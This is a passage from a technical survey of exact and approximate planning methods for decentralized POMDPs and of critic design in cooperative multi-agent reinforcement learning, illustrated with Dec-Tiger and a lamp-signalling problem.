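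These results describe the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. The exact methods below differ in which joint policies they skip.

### Building policies backward from the last stage

Planning backward means building plans for later steps before the joint policy for earlier steps has been determined. Backward dynamic programming, which Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein introduced in 2004, therefore keeps every plan that might be useful.

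A plan for the last $k$ stages is a policy tree. It has an action at the root and, for each observation that could follow, a tree for the remaining $k-1$ stages. The planner starts with single actions and repeatedly builds all trees that are one stage longer. From $m$ trees, an agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|\Omega_i|$ observations gets $|A_i|\,m^{|\Omega_i|}$ new ones. In Dec-Tiger, without deletions, an agent's 3 trees become 27 and then 2,187. After each round, the planner deletes trees that aren't needed for an optimal joint policy. Once the trees span the whole horizon, it evaluates every combination of one remaining tree per agent from the starting distribution and picks the best.

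As Oliehoek and colleagues explain, the value of an agent's policy tree depends on the state and on the partner's tree. The planner can delete a tree if, for every probability distribution over states and partner trees, some other tree of the same agent does at least as well. It can test this with a linear program. Deleting one agent's tree leaves fewer distributions to check when testing the partner's trees, so the planner may then be able to delete some of those too. It therefore alternates between the agents until it can delete no more.

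Of the 27 two-stage trees in Dec-Tiger, 18 begin by opening a door, after which the sound carries no information. In 12 of these, the second action depends on the sound. The value of such a tree is the average of the values of two simpler trees, each of which uses one of the two actions regardless of the sound. One of the simpler trees is always at least as good, so the planner can delete all 12. At most 15 trees remain, and the next round produces at most 675 trees instead of 2,187.

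The test has to cover distributions over states and partner policies, not just each pair separately. The condition that Karabulut and Braun print compares trees separately for each state and partner policy, although their linear program does use distributions. Taken literally, the condition would delete listening at the last stage of Dec-Tiger, because an agent that knew the tiger's position and its partner's action would always do better by opening one of the doors. But the agents know neither, and the optimal policy has them listen after mixed sounds.

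Backward dynamic programming uses the starting distribution only at the end, so the same trees work for any starting distribution. But it also keeps trees that are useful only for distributions that no joint policy can produce from the actual start.

### Searching forward with an upper bound

A forward search starts from the actual starting distribution and extends joint policies one stage at a time. *MAA* (2012), by Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, first appeared in 2005 and introduced multiagent A\*, the first complete and optimal heuristic search of this kind.

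The search keeps a list of past joint policies, beginning with the empty one. Each policy's score is the exact expected reward for the stages it covers plus an upper bound on the reward from the remaining stages. The search repeatedly takes the highest-scoring entry and extends it by every possible joint decision rule for the next stage. When this produces complete joint policies, the search records the best value found so far and deletes all entries whose scores are no higher. It ends when the list is empty. The bound never underestimates, so any entry that could lead to a better joint policy scores above the best value found and is not deleted.

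In the lamp problem, all three earlier bounds give agent 1's rules the same scores, which are 1.0 for never lighting the lamp, 0.96 for lighting it only for a 1, 0.94 for lighting it only for a 0 and 0.9 for always lighting it. The search first extends the rule with the highest score and finds that no joint policy with this rule is worth more than 0.6. It then extends the rule of lighting the lamp only for a 1, finds a joint policy worth 0.96 and deletes the other two rules because their scores are lower. By then it has evaluated 8 of the 16 joint policies. Forward-sweep policy computation would have kept only the rule of never lighting the lamp.

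In their 2008 experiments, Oliehoek and colleagues also measured how much the choice of bound matters to this search. These are their results for Dec-Tiger at horizon 4:

| Bound | Joint policies scored, partial or complete | Search time | Three-stage joint policies extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ | 37,536,938,118 | 431,776 s (5 days) | 872 |
| $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ | 559,653,390 | 5,961 s (1.7 hours) | 13 |
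| $Q_{\text{BG}}$ | 301,333,698 | 3,208 s (53 minutes) | 7 |

The last column follows from the totals, since each three-stage joint policy has $3^{16} = 43{,}046{,}721$ extensions. Computing $Q_{\text{BG}}$ took less than a second. Scoring every complete joint policy would have taken about 70 years at the speed of the search that used $Q_{\text{BG}}$. In a problem where two nodes share a broadcast channel, the searches with the two tighter bounds finished horizon 5 in about five seconds, while the search with $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ had not finished after five days.

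The last column also shows that an even better bound could gain little. Even with a perfect bound, the search would have to extend one three-stage joint policy and score the 43 million four-stage joint policies that result. At horizon 5, extending one four-stage joint policy produces $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ joint policies.

### Smaller extensions

Later methods therefore make the extension step smaller, for example by merging equivalent histories. After three rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, merging leaves each agent with four histories instead of eight, so the last stage has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ joint decision rules instead of 43 million. The planner has to repeat the merging for each past joint policy, but it can start from the clusters it found one stage earlier.

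*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) combines this with incremental expansion. When the planner expands an entry, it searches the stage's Bayesian game for the joint decision rule with the highest score, adds only that extension to the list and puts the original entry back with the same score. It looks for the next-best rule only if the original entry returns to the top of the list, so it never generates most extensions.

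In 2023, Koops and colleagues introduced a search that builds each joint decision rule in small steps. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), which builds on that work, describes this small-step search as fixing the action for one merged history of one agent at a time. The search goes through the stages in order and, within each stage, through each agent's histories. In Dec-Tiger, each partial joint policy then has at most three extensions. Without merging, a complete joint policy for horizon 4 takes 30 steps instead of 4, but the search can abandon a joint decision rule after fixing only a few of its actions. The 2023 algorithm is called recursive because it computes its upper bounds by running smaller searches of the same kind.

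### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

Sequential central planning applies a similar idea to occupancy states. Peralez and colleagues split the maximization in the Bellman equation by agent:

$$\max_{\delta} Q(\sigma,\delta) = \max_{\delta_1}\, \max_{\delta_2}\, Q\big(\sigma,\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle\big).$$

The planner chooses agent 1's rule, includes the resulting actions in an enlarged occupancy state, and then chooses agent 2's rule. This order applies only during planning, so the agents still act at the same time and agent 2 does not see agent 1's action. Choosing the rules one at a time loses no value because the planner evaluates each rule for agent 1 by the highest value that agent 2's rule can achieve with it.

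Having the agents take turns reduces computation because the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. When it is agent 2's turn, the enlarged occupancy state already contains agent 1's action. For any one linear function, the expected value is then a sum with one term for each of agent 2's histories, and the planner can choose the best action in each term separately. When it is agent 1's turn, the linear function already fixes what agent 2 will do, so the planner can also choose agent 1's action separately for each history. At the last stage of Dec-Tiger with horizon 4, the planner compares 3 actions for each of 8 histories, or 24 numbers for each agent and linear function, instead of 43 million joint rules.

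Each such step takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. Each stage now has one step per agent, and the occupancy state still grows exponentially with the horizon, so the method is consistent with NEXP-completeness.

### What the newest solvers reach

Peralez and colleagues tested sequential planning with a learning algorithm called oSARSA, which keeps a single linear function per step and sometimes accepts a worse policy to avoid getting stuck. It approaches the optimum in the limit, but a run that stops early does not show how close its policy is to optimal. They allowed one hour on one processor core and reported the best of three runs. With two agents, the algorithm produced policies for horizons up to 100. At horizon 10, it handled five agents in Dec-Tiger and seven in the recycling-robot problem. When the same algorithm chose all the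 agents' rules together, it ran out of time on five-agent Dec-Tiger at horizon 4. In the two-agent box-pushing problem at horizon 100, the joint version found a policy worth 1,895, and the sequential version found one worth 2,366.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) compares its method with two others. The table adds the sequential planner's values for two-agent Dec-Tiger.

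| Horizon | Occupancy-state search (Dibangoye and colleagues, 2016) | Approximate A\* search (Koops and colleagues, 2024) | Sequential planning | Two memory states per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| 20 | 28.75 | 29.12 | 30.37 | 27.63 |
| 50 | 80.66 | 81.03 | not reported | 54.11 |
| 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 170.91 | 120.30 |

The approximate A\* search reached horizon 2,000 in the recycling-robot problem. It does not guarantee an optimal policy, but it computes an upper bound on the optimal value, which shows how far a policy might fall short.

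### Improving one agent at a time

The last column of the table comes from methods that improve one agent's policy while the others stay fixed. Nair and colleagues introduced an early version, joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), which starts from a random joint policy and picks one agent to improve. That agent can treat its partners as part of the environment, so it faces a POMDP whose state consists of the true state and the partners' observation histories. JESP solves this POMDP, moves on to the next agent, and stops when no agent's policy changes.

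The value never falls during this process, but the result may be only a local optimum, where no agent can raise the value by changing its policy alone. In the lamp problem, never lighting the lamp and always guessing 0 is one such local optimum.

The joint policy it ends with depends on the initial policy. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, two agents receive a reward of 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 if they choose differently. Suppose each initially chooses $a$ with probability 0.9. Each agent's expected reward is then 0.8 for $a$ and −8.4 for $b$, so both settle on $a$ and receive 2. They reach 6 only if the initial probability of $a$ is below 4/7.

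Sinha and colleagues try to avoid such outcomes by starting with an objective that gives high rewards extra weight:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \times \text{reward}}\big].$$

In the example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.55 makes $b$ the better response even when the partner chooses $a$ with probability 0.9. The algorithm gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so it ends by maximizing ordinary expected reward. It also moves only partway toward each improved policy, so other actions keep some probability for longer. In box pushing at horizon 100, using both techniques gave a value of 2,352, while using either one alone gave at most 772.

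Best-response methods are useful when an occupancy state would have to cover too many joint histories. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) uses a variant of JESP for problems with thousands of observations per agent. The number of joint histories can be large even with deterministic dynamics, because uncertainty about the starting state allows many different observation sequences.

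### Limiting memory

Sinha and colleagues also limit each agent to a few memory states. At each stage, an agent uses its latest observation and current memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. The number of cases per stage no longer grows with the horizon, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory. However, the agents can't follow any policy that requires them to distinguish more histories than their memory can represent.

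The loss from limiting memory varies greatly between problems. With a single memory state, agents can react only to their latest observation. At horizon 100, they still achieved a value of 2,229 in box pushing, compared with 2,421 with four memory states. In the Mars-rover problem, one memory state gave 252.6 and three gave 253.9. In Dec-Tiger, the values for one to four memory states were −123, 120, 145 and 152. Sinha and colleagues conclude that how much memory the agents need is an important part of a problem's difficulty, along with the problem's size.

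In Dec-Tiger, however, most of the loss comes from the search rather than limited memory. The optimal three-stage policy needs only two memory states, since an agent can store the first sound and compare it with the second. The rules may differ from stage to stage, so the agents can repeat this policy 33 times and listen once more at the end. That earns 33 × 5.1908 − 2 = 169.30, whereas the algorithm found a policy worth only 120.30 with the same memory. The algorithm falls 51 points short of the best value in the table, 170.91, and the search accounts for at least 49 of those points.

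The search can get stuck because it changes an agent's rule at only one stage at a time. Suppose both agents always listen and never use their memory. To benefit from memory, an agent needs one rule that stores a sound and a later rule that uses it, so changing either rule alone doesn't help. Opening a door after a single sound while the partner listens earns −7.5 on average, which is worse than listening. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the gradual updates with full ones, the algorithm ended with a value of −200 at horizon 100, the same as always listening.

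A single agent could improve this outcome by changing its whole policy, so it is not a local optimum in the usual sense. Sinha and colleagues define a local optimum in that sense, as a joint policy that no single agent can improve, but their convergence guarantee covers only changes to one agent's rule at one stage. At horizon 3, if one agent always listens, the other's best response raises the value from −6 to −0.28, and the first agent's best response to that policy gives the optimum of 5.19.

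Seuken and Zilberstein's memory-bounded dynamic programming limits the planner's memory by keeping only a fixed number of policy trees per agent after each round. It keeps the trees that do best on state distributions produced by simple heuristic policies. With three trees kept per agent in Dec-Tiger, each round creates 27 trees per agent and 729 pairs to evaluate, however long the horizon, so the running time grows linearly with the horizon. However, the planner may discard a tree that is part of the optimal joint policy.

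### Counting policies for interchangeable agents

Large teams often contain groups of identical agents. Karabulut and Braun assume that the agents in a group have the same actions and observations, and that swapping two of them changes neither the probabilities nor the rewards. The value then depends on how many agents in each group follow each policy, not on which ones. In Dec-Tiger with horizon 2, each agent has 27 policies, and tracking only these counts reduces the 729 joint policies to 378. For twelve interchangeable agents with 27 policies each, it reduces $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ joint policies to 2.7 billion.

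An earlier approach counted actions and observations instead, which led to more policies. A group's policy had to specify, for every possible count of observations, how many agents take each action. There are 1,296 such policies in the two-agent example.

If each agent has $J$ policies, a group of $N$ agents has

$$\binom{N+J-1}{J-1}$$

possible counts. This is a polynomial in $N$, but its degree is $J-1$, which for Dec-Tiger is 26 at horizon 2 and 2,186 at horizon 3. The method therefore suits large groups and very short horizons. Karabulut and Braun acknowledge that it pays off only when the number of agents is large enough. They also build counting into backward dynamic programming, where deleting unnecessary trees keeps $J$ smaller, and prove that the results are the same as without counting. They report no running times.

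### Choosing a method and checking its result

With few agents and stages, a forward search with merged histories and a tight bound can find an optimal joint policy and prove its optimality. Backward dynamic programming is more suitable if the starting distribution is not yet known. At longer horizons or with more agents, sequential planning can find good policies, and an upper bound on the optimal value shows how far from optimal they could be. If there are too many observations for an occupancy state to be practical, or the agents have little memory, a best-response method is a good option, preferably run from many starting points.

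The first step in checking a reported optimum is to evaluate the joint policy exactly on the same model, with the same horizon, discounting and rule for what happens after a door opens. The resulting value is only a lower bound on the optimum. Proving that no better policy exists requires a matching upper bound or a completed search with a valid bound. Taking the best of several runs does not prove this, nor does showing that no single agent can improve the joint policy.

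Solutions for shorter horizons offer a further check. In Dec-Tiger, the agents can follow an optimal policy for $a$ stages and then start afresh with one for $b$ stages. If $W(h)$ is the optimal value at horizon $h$, then

$$W(a+b) \geq W(a) + W(b).$$

When the agents start afresh, the tiger may be more likely to be behind one door than the other. But swapping left and right throughout a policy swaps its values for the tiger's two positions, so either the second policy or its mirror image has a value of at least $W(b)$.

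The values for horizons 6 and 8 are 10.38 and 12.22. Following the six-stage policy twice and then the eight-stage policy therefore earns 32.98 over 20 stages. This is more than any solver in the table achieved at horizon 20, and more than the 31.58 that Sinha and colleagues obtained with three memory states. At horizon 50, following the six-stage policy seven times and the eight-stage policy once earns about 84.9, while the best value in the table is 81.03. So none of these solvers found an optimal policy at either horizon, although Sinha and colleagues describe most of the values they compare against as optimal or nearly optimal.

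At horizon 100, repeating the three-stage policy 32 times and then following the four-stage policy earns 170.91, which equals the best value in the table. A high value at a long horizon in Dec-Tiger may therefore show only that a solver can solve the problem for a few stages and repeat the resulting policy.

The same check works for larger teams. For Dec-Tiger with five agents, Peralez and colleagues report values of −4.00 at horizon 2, −0.16 at horizon 6 and −5.43 at horizon 8. Following the six-stage policy and then listening twice would earn −4.16 over eight stages, which is better than the reported −5.43.

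## Learning value functions from experience

Planning requires the complete model. In reinforcement learning, the team instead improves its policies using the rewards it collects over many episodes, usually in a simulator. The simulator tracks the true state, so designers can use it during training even though the agents will never see it when they act. Researchers call this centralized training for decentralized execution. Designers again have to choose between states and histories, this time as the input to the learned value function.

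### Critics and the policy gradient

An actor-critic method trains a policy for each agent, which maps the agent's own history to action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the values used to improve the policies. The agents need only the policies during execution, so the critic can use information that no agent has. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, two influential methods, COMA and MADDPG, popularized critics that take the state as input, on the intuition that the state would help with partial observability.

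Lyu and colleagues compare critics with four kinds of input:

| Critic | Input | What the input leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-history critic | $\theta_i, a_i$ | The state and what the other agents have seen and done |
| Joint-history critic | $\theta, a$ | The state |
| State critic | $s, a$ | What any agent has seen and done |
| History-state critic | $\theta, s, a$ | Nothing |

Each estimates expected future reward under the agents' current policies, not under optimal ones. If $w_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change them:

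$$\nabla_{w_i} V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_t^\pi(\theta_t,a_t)\, \nabla_{w_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid \theta_{i,t})\Big].$$

The last factor depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. A critic's estimate $X$ can therefore replace $Q_t^\pi(\theta_t,a_t)$ without changing the expected gradient if its average, given that history and action, is right up to a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta_i,a_i] = Q_i^\pi(\theta_i,a_i) + c(\theta_i).$$

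Here $Q_i^\pi$ is the individual-history value, and $c$ can be any function of the agent's history, because adding the same amount to the values of all the agent's actions does not change which action it should prefer.

An accurate joint-history critic meets this condition because averaging its values over the teammates' histories and actions gives $Q_i^\pi$. An accurate history-state critic also meets it, because averaging its values over the joint belief gives the joint-history values. Baisero and Amato prove this for a single agent, and Lyu and colleagues extend it to teams. A state critic may not meet the condition, because its values average over all the histories that could have led to a state.

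### How a state critic can mislead the agents

Many implementations learn only a value $V(s)$ for each state and estimate an action's value as the reward received plus the value of the next state. Using the critic's own estimate in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping.

Suppose two agents in Dec-Tiger already follow the optimal four-stage policy, in which each opens a door only after three matching sounds. They also try other actions, but very rarely. At stage 2, agent 1 has heard "left" twice, and its partner is about to listen. The table compares agent 1's two main options, using a state critic that also takes the stage as input.

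| Agent 1's action at stage 2 | Expected immediate reward | True future reward | True total | Future reward from the state critic | Total from the state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | 12.99 | 10.99 | 10.80 | 8.80 |
| Open the right-hand door | 5.68 | −18.39 | −12.71 | 10.80 | 16.48 |

If agent 1 opens the door, the problem resets. Agent 1 knows this and listens at the last stage, but its partner does not know and may open a door based on sounds from before the reset. The state critic does not account for this loss because the state at stage 3 consists only of the tiger's position. It has learned that a team in that state earns 10.80 on average, because the team has almost always listened three times by then. Under the true values, listening is better than opening the door by 23.70, but the state critic rates opening the door 7.68 higher. Training would therefore push the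 agents away from a policy that is already optimal.

The error comes from bootstrapping. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient is unbiased if the method sums the actual rewards until the end of the episode and subtracts $V(s)$ only as a baseline. Given its history, an agent chooses its action independently of the state, so the baseline has the same average for all of its actions.

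### When a state critic is unbiased

A state critic is safe if the history doesn't help predict future rewards once the state and the joint action are known. This holds when every agent reacts only to its latest observation, and that observation depends only on the latest joint action and the new state. The earlier history then has no effect on what the agents do next, so $Q^\pi(\theta,s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)$.

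Lyu and colleagues also require each state to produce a fixed observation. This condition is necessary for $V(s)$ to average to the correct value for every history, because the agent's current action depends on the observation it received. It is not necessary for action values, which take the current action as given.

The lamp problem meets the condition. Agent 1 reacts to the bit and agent 2 reacts to the lamp, so a state critic that knows the stage is unbiased. The critic evaluates the guesses that agent 2 actually makes, so it avoids the error of maximizing over joint actions at each state, which led the team to keep the lamp off. If agent 2 guesses 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, then when the bit is 1, the critic correctly assigns 0.9 to lighting the lamp and 0 to leaving it dark.

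An unbiased critic does not ensure that the agents learn to signal. If both agents start by acting at random, agent 2 guesses correctly half the time whatever the lamp shows, so leaving the lamp off is worth 0.5 and lighting it is worth 0.4. Because the lamp carries no information yet, agent 2's best guess is 0. With any of the four critics, the first updates move the team toward the local optimum of never lighting the lamp and always guessing 0.

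Lyu and colleagues show the same difficulty in a game where two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first action, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. When agent 2 acts at random, agent 1's three actions are worth −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 on average. In 50 runs per method, agents settled on the third action, for a reward of 5, whether they were trained with individual-history critics or a joint-history critic. A single controller that chose both actions learned to earn 11. The joint-history critic contains the information that 11 is available, but each agent's gradient averages over its partner's current behavior.

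### Variance and the difficulty of learning the values

Giving exact critics more information can make the gradient noisier. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance is at least as high with a joint-history critic as with individual-history critics, and at least as high with a history-state critic as with a joint-history critic. In one of their examples, two agents make breakfast, earning 3 for cereal with milk and 0 for cereal with vodka. If the partner picks the drink at random, an individual critic always gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a joint critic gives it 3 or 0 depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the joint critic's updates vary more.

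Real critics have to learn their values from samples, and extra information can help them do so. The individual critic must average over drinks it never observes, while the joint critic can learn each combination's reward after a few tries. Which critic works better in practice depends on whether the added variance in the gradient matters more than the error in the learned values.

Adding the state to a history critic could help even though the history value is already the correct one. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state acts as a useful summary feature. Without it, a network has to learn which parts of a long history matter and work out the belief from them. The state gives the network a noisy version of that belief.

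### What the experiments found

Baisero and Amato compared three critics on eight single-agent navigation tasks, tuning each method and running it 20 times. In the Heaven-Hell tasks, for example, the agent must visit a priest to find out which of two exits is good.

| Tasks | State critic | History critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Failed | Failed | Learned the task |
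| Shopping (two sizes) | Slow, with a worse final policy | Learned the task | Faster, better or both |
| Car-Flag | Learned the task | Failed | As good as the state critic |
| Cleaner | Collapsed during training | Learned the task | As good as the history critic |
| Memory rooms (two sizes) | Failed | Learned the task | As good as the history critic |

At the fork between the two exits in Heaven-Hell, the state critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, so it gave the agent no reason to make the visit. The history-state critic gave a higher value after the visit.

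In their 2022 experiments with teams, Lyu and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In Dec-Tiger, the history critic clearly outperformed the state critic, and the history-state critic did best. The history-state critic also had a clear advantage in box pushing and in a multi-agent version of Cleaner. Agents do not need to remember anything in two other tasks, one where they try to meet on a grid and one where an agent holds a door open for its partner, so a state critic should do little harm there.

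State critics had the best overall results in most of the StarCraft scenarios, where each agent controls one combat unit and sees only nearby units. Lyu and colleagues offer several reasons. Distant units rarely affect what an agent should do, so histories that lead to the same state have similar values and the state critic's bias is small. The state critic also has an easier learning problem, because an agent's observation is the state with distant units removed, while its history contains outdated information that a network must learn to ignore.

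In their later study of a broader set of tasks, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between critics on most tasks. Individual-history critics did best on tasks where stable policies mattered, which is consistent with their lower variance.

### Reusing the policy's memory

A history critic must process histories of any length, so it usually has its own recurrent network. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* shows that the critic does not need this network if it receives both the state and the memory $z$ into which a recurrent policy already compresses its history.

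The proof follows one step of the process. The policy chooses its action using only $z$. The environment's response depends only on the state and the action, and the next memory depends only on $z$, the action and the new observation. The pair $(s,z)$ therefore determines the probabilities of everything that follows, and

$$V^\pi(s,z) = V^\pi(s,\theta).$$

This holds even if the memory discards information that would help identify the state. The memory alone would not be enough, because two histories with the same $z$ may imply different beliefs about the state. The critic's training error does not change the memory network, which learns only from the policy's updates.

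The idea was tested in a simulated chase between two small drones. The pursuer has 10 seconds to come within 20 centimeters of the evader, using 64-by-64-pixel images that show depth and where the evader is. One arena is open, and the other has a wall with a gap. During training, the critic also receives the positions and movements of both drones and which of four fixed strategies the evader is using. Each critic had 20 runs of 51.2 million steps.

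In both arenas, the memory-state critic did at least as well as the history-state critic and learned faster. The two critics have identical values when computed exactly, so the advantage must come from easier learning. The memory-state critic matched the state critic in the open arena and was only slightly better in the arena with the wall, where the evader is often out of sight.

Another critic received the state, the current observation and the previous action. Agents trained with it never learned to catch the evader. The researchers take this to confirm that the critic needs the policy's memory. But the state critic also lacks that memory and did nearly as well as the best method, so the failure probably has another cause.

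Only the pursuer learns in this experiment, so it does not test a team. The proof extends to a team if the critic receives the state and every agent's memory, $(s,z_1,\dots,z_n)$, because each agent's next action depends only on its own memory. Evaluating policies represented as graphs relies on the same fact. If the critic received only one agent's memory, it would again have to average over the teammates' possible memories.

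### A bias that extra memory did not remove

A network that is given the history might not use it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) studies a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. An agent observes and controls a number $v$, while a hidden number $z$ keeps pushing it away from zero. Penalties grow with the squares of $v$ and the control. The policy applies a control of $-kv$ plus exploration noise, and learning adjusts the gain $k$.

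With the best gain, 1.65, the cost is only 10.4% higher than for the best controller that uses its entire history. But at that gain, the expected learning update still increases the gain. The expected update is zero only at 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than with the best gain.

The cause is a critic that takes only $v$ as input. The hidden push offsets the control on average, so large values of $v$ persist. Without $z$ as an input, the critic cannot account for this and overestimates how much worse a large $v$ is. At the best gain, its estimated value curve bends 15 times too sharply. In this model, giving the critic both $v$ and $z$ removes the problem. This agrees with the condition for an unbiased state critic, because the policy reacts only to its latest observation.

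Gözel also trained neural networks on the problem with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Some networks received only the current $v$, and others received its last 32 values, which contain enough information to estimate $z$. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the method uses actual rewards before it relies on the critic. The table gives the median cost over five runs. For comparison, the best policy of the form $-kv$ has a cost of 0.2196.

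| $\lambda$ | Current value only | Last 32 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The extra memory made almost no difference, while looking further ahead removed most of the excess cost. The equations predict a sharp change between $\lambda = 0.98$ and 0.99. Where this change occurs depends on how long the hidden influence lasts, so the same $\lambda$ may work in one environment and fail in another.

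An exact history critic would be correct, but the trained networks behaved as if they had no history, so the study does not show that history critics are biased. It also does not cover recurrent networks. In an earlier implementation by Gözel, agents with stacked observations did reach the best memoryless cost at $\lambda=0.9$ over a shorter training run. The problem has only one agent and linear dynamics, so the results don't measure how large the effect is in a team. Looking further ahead is still a plausible remedy for teams, because it makes any method rely less on bootstrapping.

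Another option is to use the simulator's state before reinforcement learning begins. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, first train a network to predict the state from each agent's own history. The agents then learn separately, using the predictions and their latest observations but not the true state. However, a belief about the state can still omit what a teammate has observed.

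### Factoring the team's value function

Value factorization does without separate policy networks. Each agent learns a utility $U_i(\theta_i,a_i)$ and chooses the action with the highest utility. During training, the method combines the utilities into one value for the joint action. For the agents' separate choices to match the best joint choice, the following must hold for every joint history:

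$$\arg\max_a Q(\theta,a) = \Big\langle \arg\max_{a_1} U_1(\theta_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} U_n(\theta_n,a_n) \Big\rangle.$$

Researchers call this the individual-global-max condition. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy it by adding the agents' utilities. QMIX combines them with a mixing network whose output never falls when a utility rises, so each agent can still maximize its utility separately. QPLEX and other successors allow more general combinations.

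The factored function meets the condition by construction, but the centralized Q-function it is supposed to approximate may not. If the lamp stays off, the centralized function assigns 1 to the guess that matches the bit. The best joint choice therefore changes with the bit, but agent 2's history is a dark lamp in both cases, so no utility $U_2$ can rank guess 0 first in one case and guess 1 first in the other. If agent 1 lights the lamp only for a 1, agent 2 has a different history for each bit, and the conflict disappears from the histories that occur.

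The conflict matters because these methods learn from a target with a maximum in it:

$$\text{target} = r + \max_{a'} Q(\theta',a').$$

If $Q$ can be any function of joint histories, exact learning with this target gives the centralized value, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$. If $Q$ also takes the state as input and the maximum can depend on it, exact learning gives the MDP value, which is even higher. A history-state critic is unbiased in an actor-critic method because it averages over the actions that the agents' policies choose. If a maximum replaces that average, the critic is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

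Factorization limits the overestimate, but the state can bring part of it back. Suppose the lamp is always dark, agent 2 guesses at random while exploring, and the method fits the observed rewards by least squares. An additive function, as in VDN, gives guess 0 a value of 0.6 for both bits, which is what the agents can really achieve. Now let the mixing depend on the state, as in QMIX. For a 0, the mixing network can fit both guesses exactly. For a 1, it would have to reverse agent 2's ranking, which it cannot do, so the best it can manage is 0.5 for both guesses. The average maximum is

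$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

Agent 2 still guesses 0 and earns 0.6, but the learning target now overestimates the value of leaving the lamp off.

Lyu and colleagues group QMIX with methods that use both histories and states, because its utilities take histories and its mixing network takes the state. Their proof that history-state critics are unbiased is about policy gradients, so it does not extend to QMIX's maximization over actions. They also note that factorization methods have shown promising results. These methods can do well when the hidden part of the state rarely changes which action is best, as in StarCraft.

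### Do the benchmarks need histories?

Good results with state inputs are weak evidence that a method handles partial observability if the test problems barely require memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Abel, 2026) examined 37 scenarios from five widely used benchmark families, including the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In over half of them, policies that react only to the current observation matched policies with memory. When agents coordinated, they often relied more on brittle patterns of synchronized action than on one agent's behavior influencing another's later choices.

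*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise found that many common benchmarks do not require agents to reason over time. When the researchers modified a task to require memory, recurrent policies outperformed memoryless ones by a large margin, so the networks could evidently use memory when it helped.

Equal scores still do not prove that a task needs no memory, since training may fail to find a policy that uses it. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which robots can collect small items alone but must collect large ones together. Each robot sees only its own battery level, so it has to estimate its partner's from past events. With each of the three critics tested, the robots failed to learn to collect large items and settled on policies that hardly need memory. Comparing the learned policies would suggest that memory is useless here, although a better policy would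 use it.

### Choosing a critic

Training policies with and without memory on the same task is a sensible first test of whether memory is needed. If they perform equally well, comparing both with an exact planner's solution to a smaller version of the problem will show whether both fall short of the optimal value. Dec-Tiger and the lamp problem are useful for checking the code, because their optimal values are known.

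If memory does not help even there, and observations depend only on the latest joint action and new state, a state critic is a reasonable choice and may be the easiest to train. If agents have to gather or remember information, the critic should receive histories as well as the state. A memory-state critic, which takes every agent's memory in place of the full histories, can use a smaller network, but its advantage in teams is untested. Without a simulator that exposes the state, individual-history critics are unbiased and have the lowest gradient variance.

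Early in training, a designer can compare the critic's values for pairs of situations with the same state but different histories, such as before and after an agent has gathered information. If the values do not differ where they should, the critic is either not receiving the histories or not using them. The designer can then increase $\lambda$ to check quickly whether bootstrapping is causing the poor results. If the values look right but the agents still settle on a safe, inferior joint policy, another critic is unlikely to help, and the designer should try different starting policies or more exploration.
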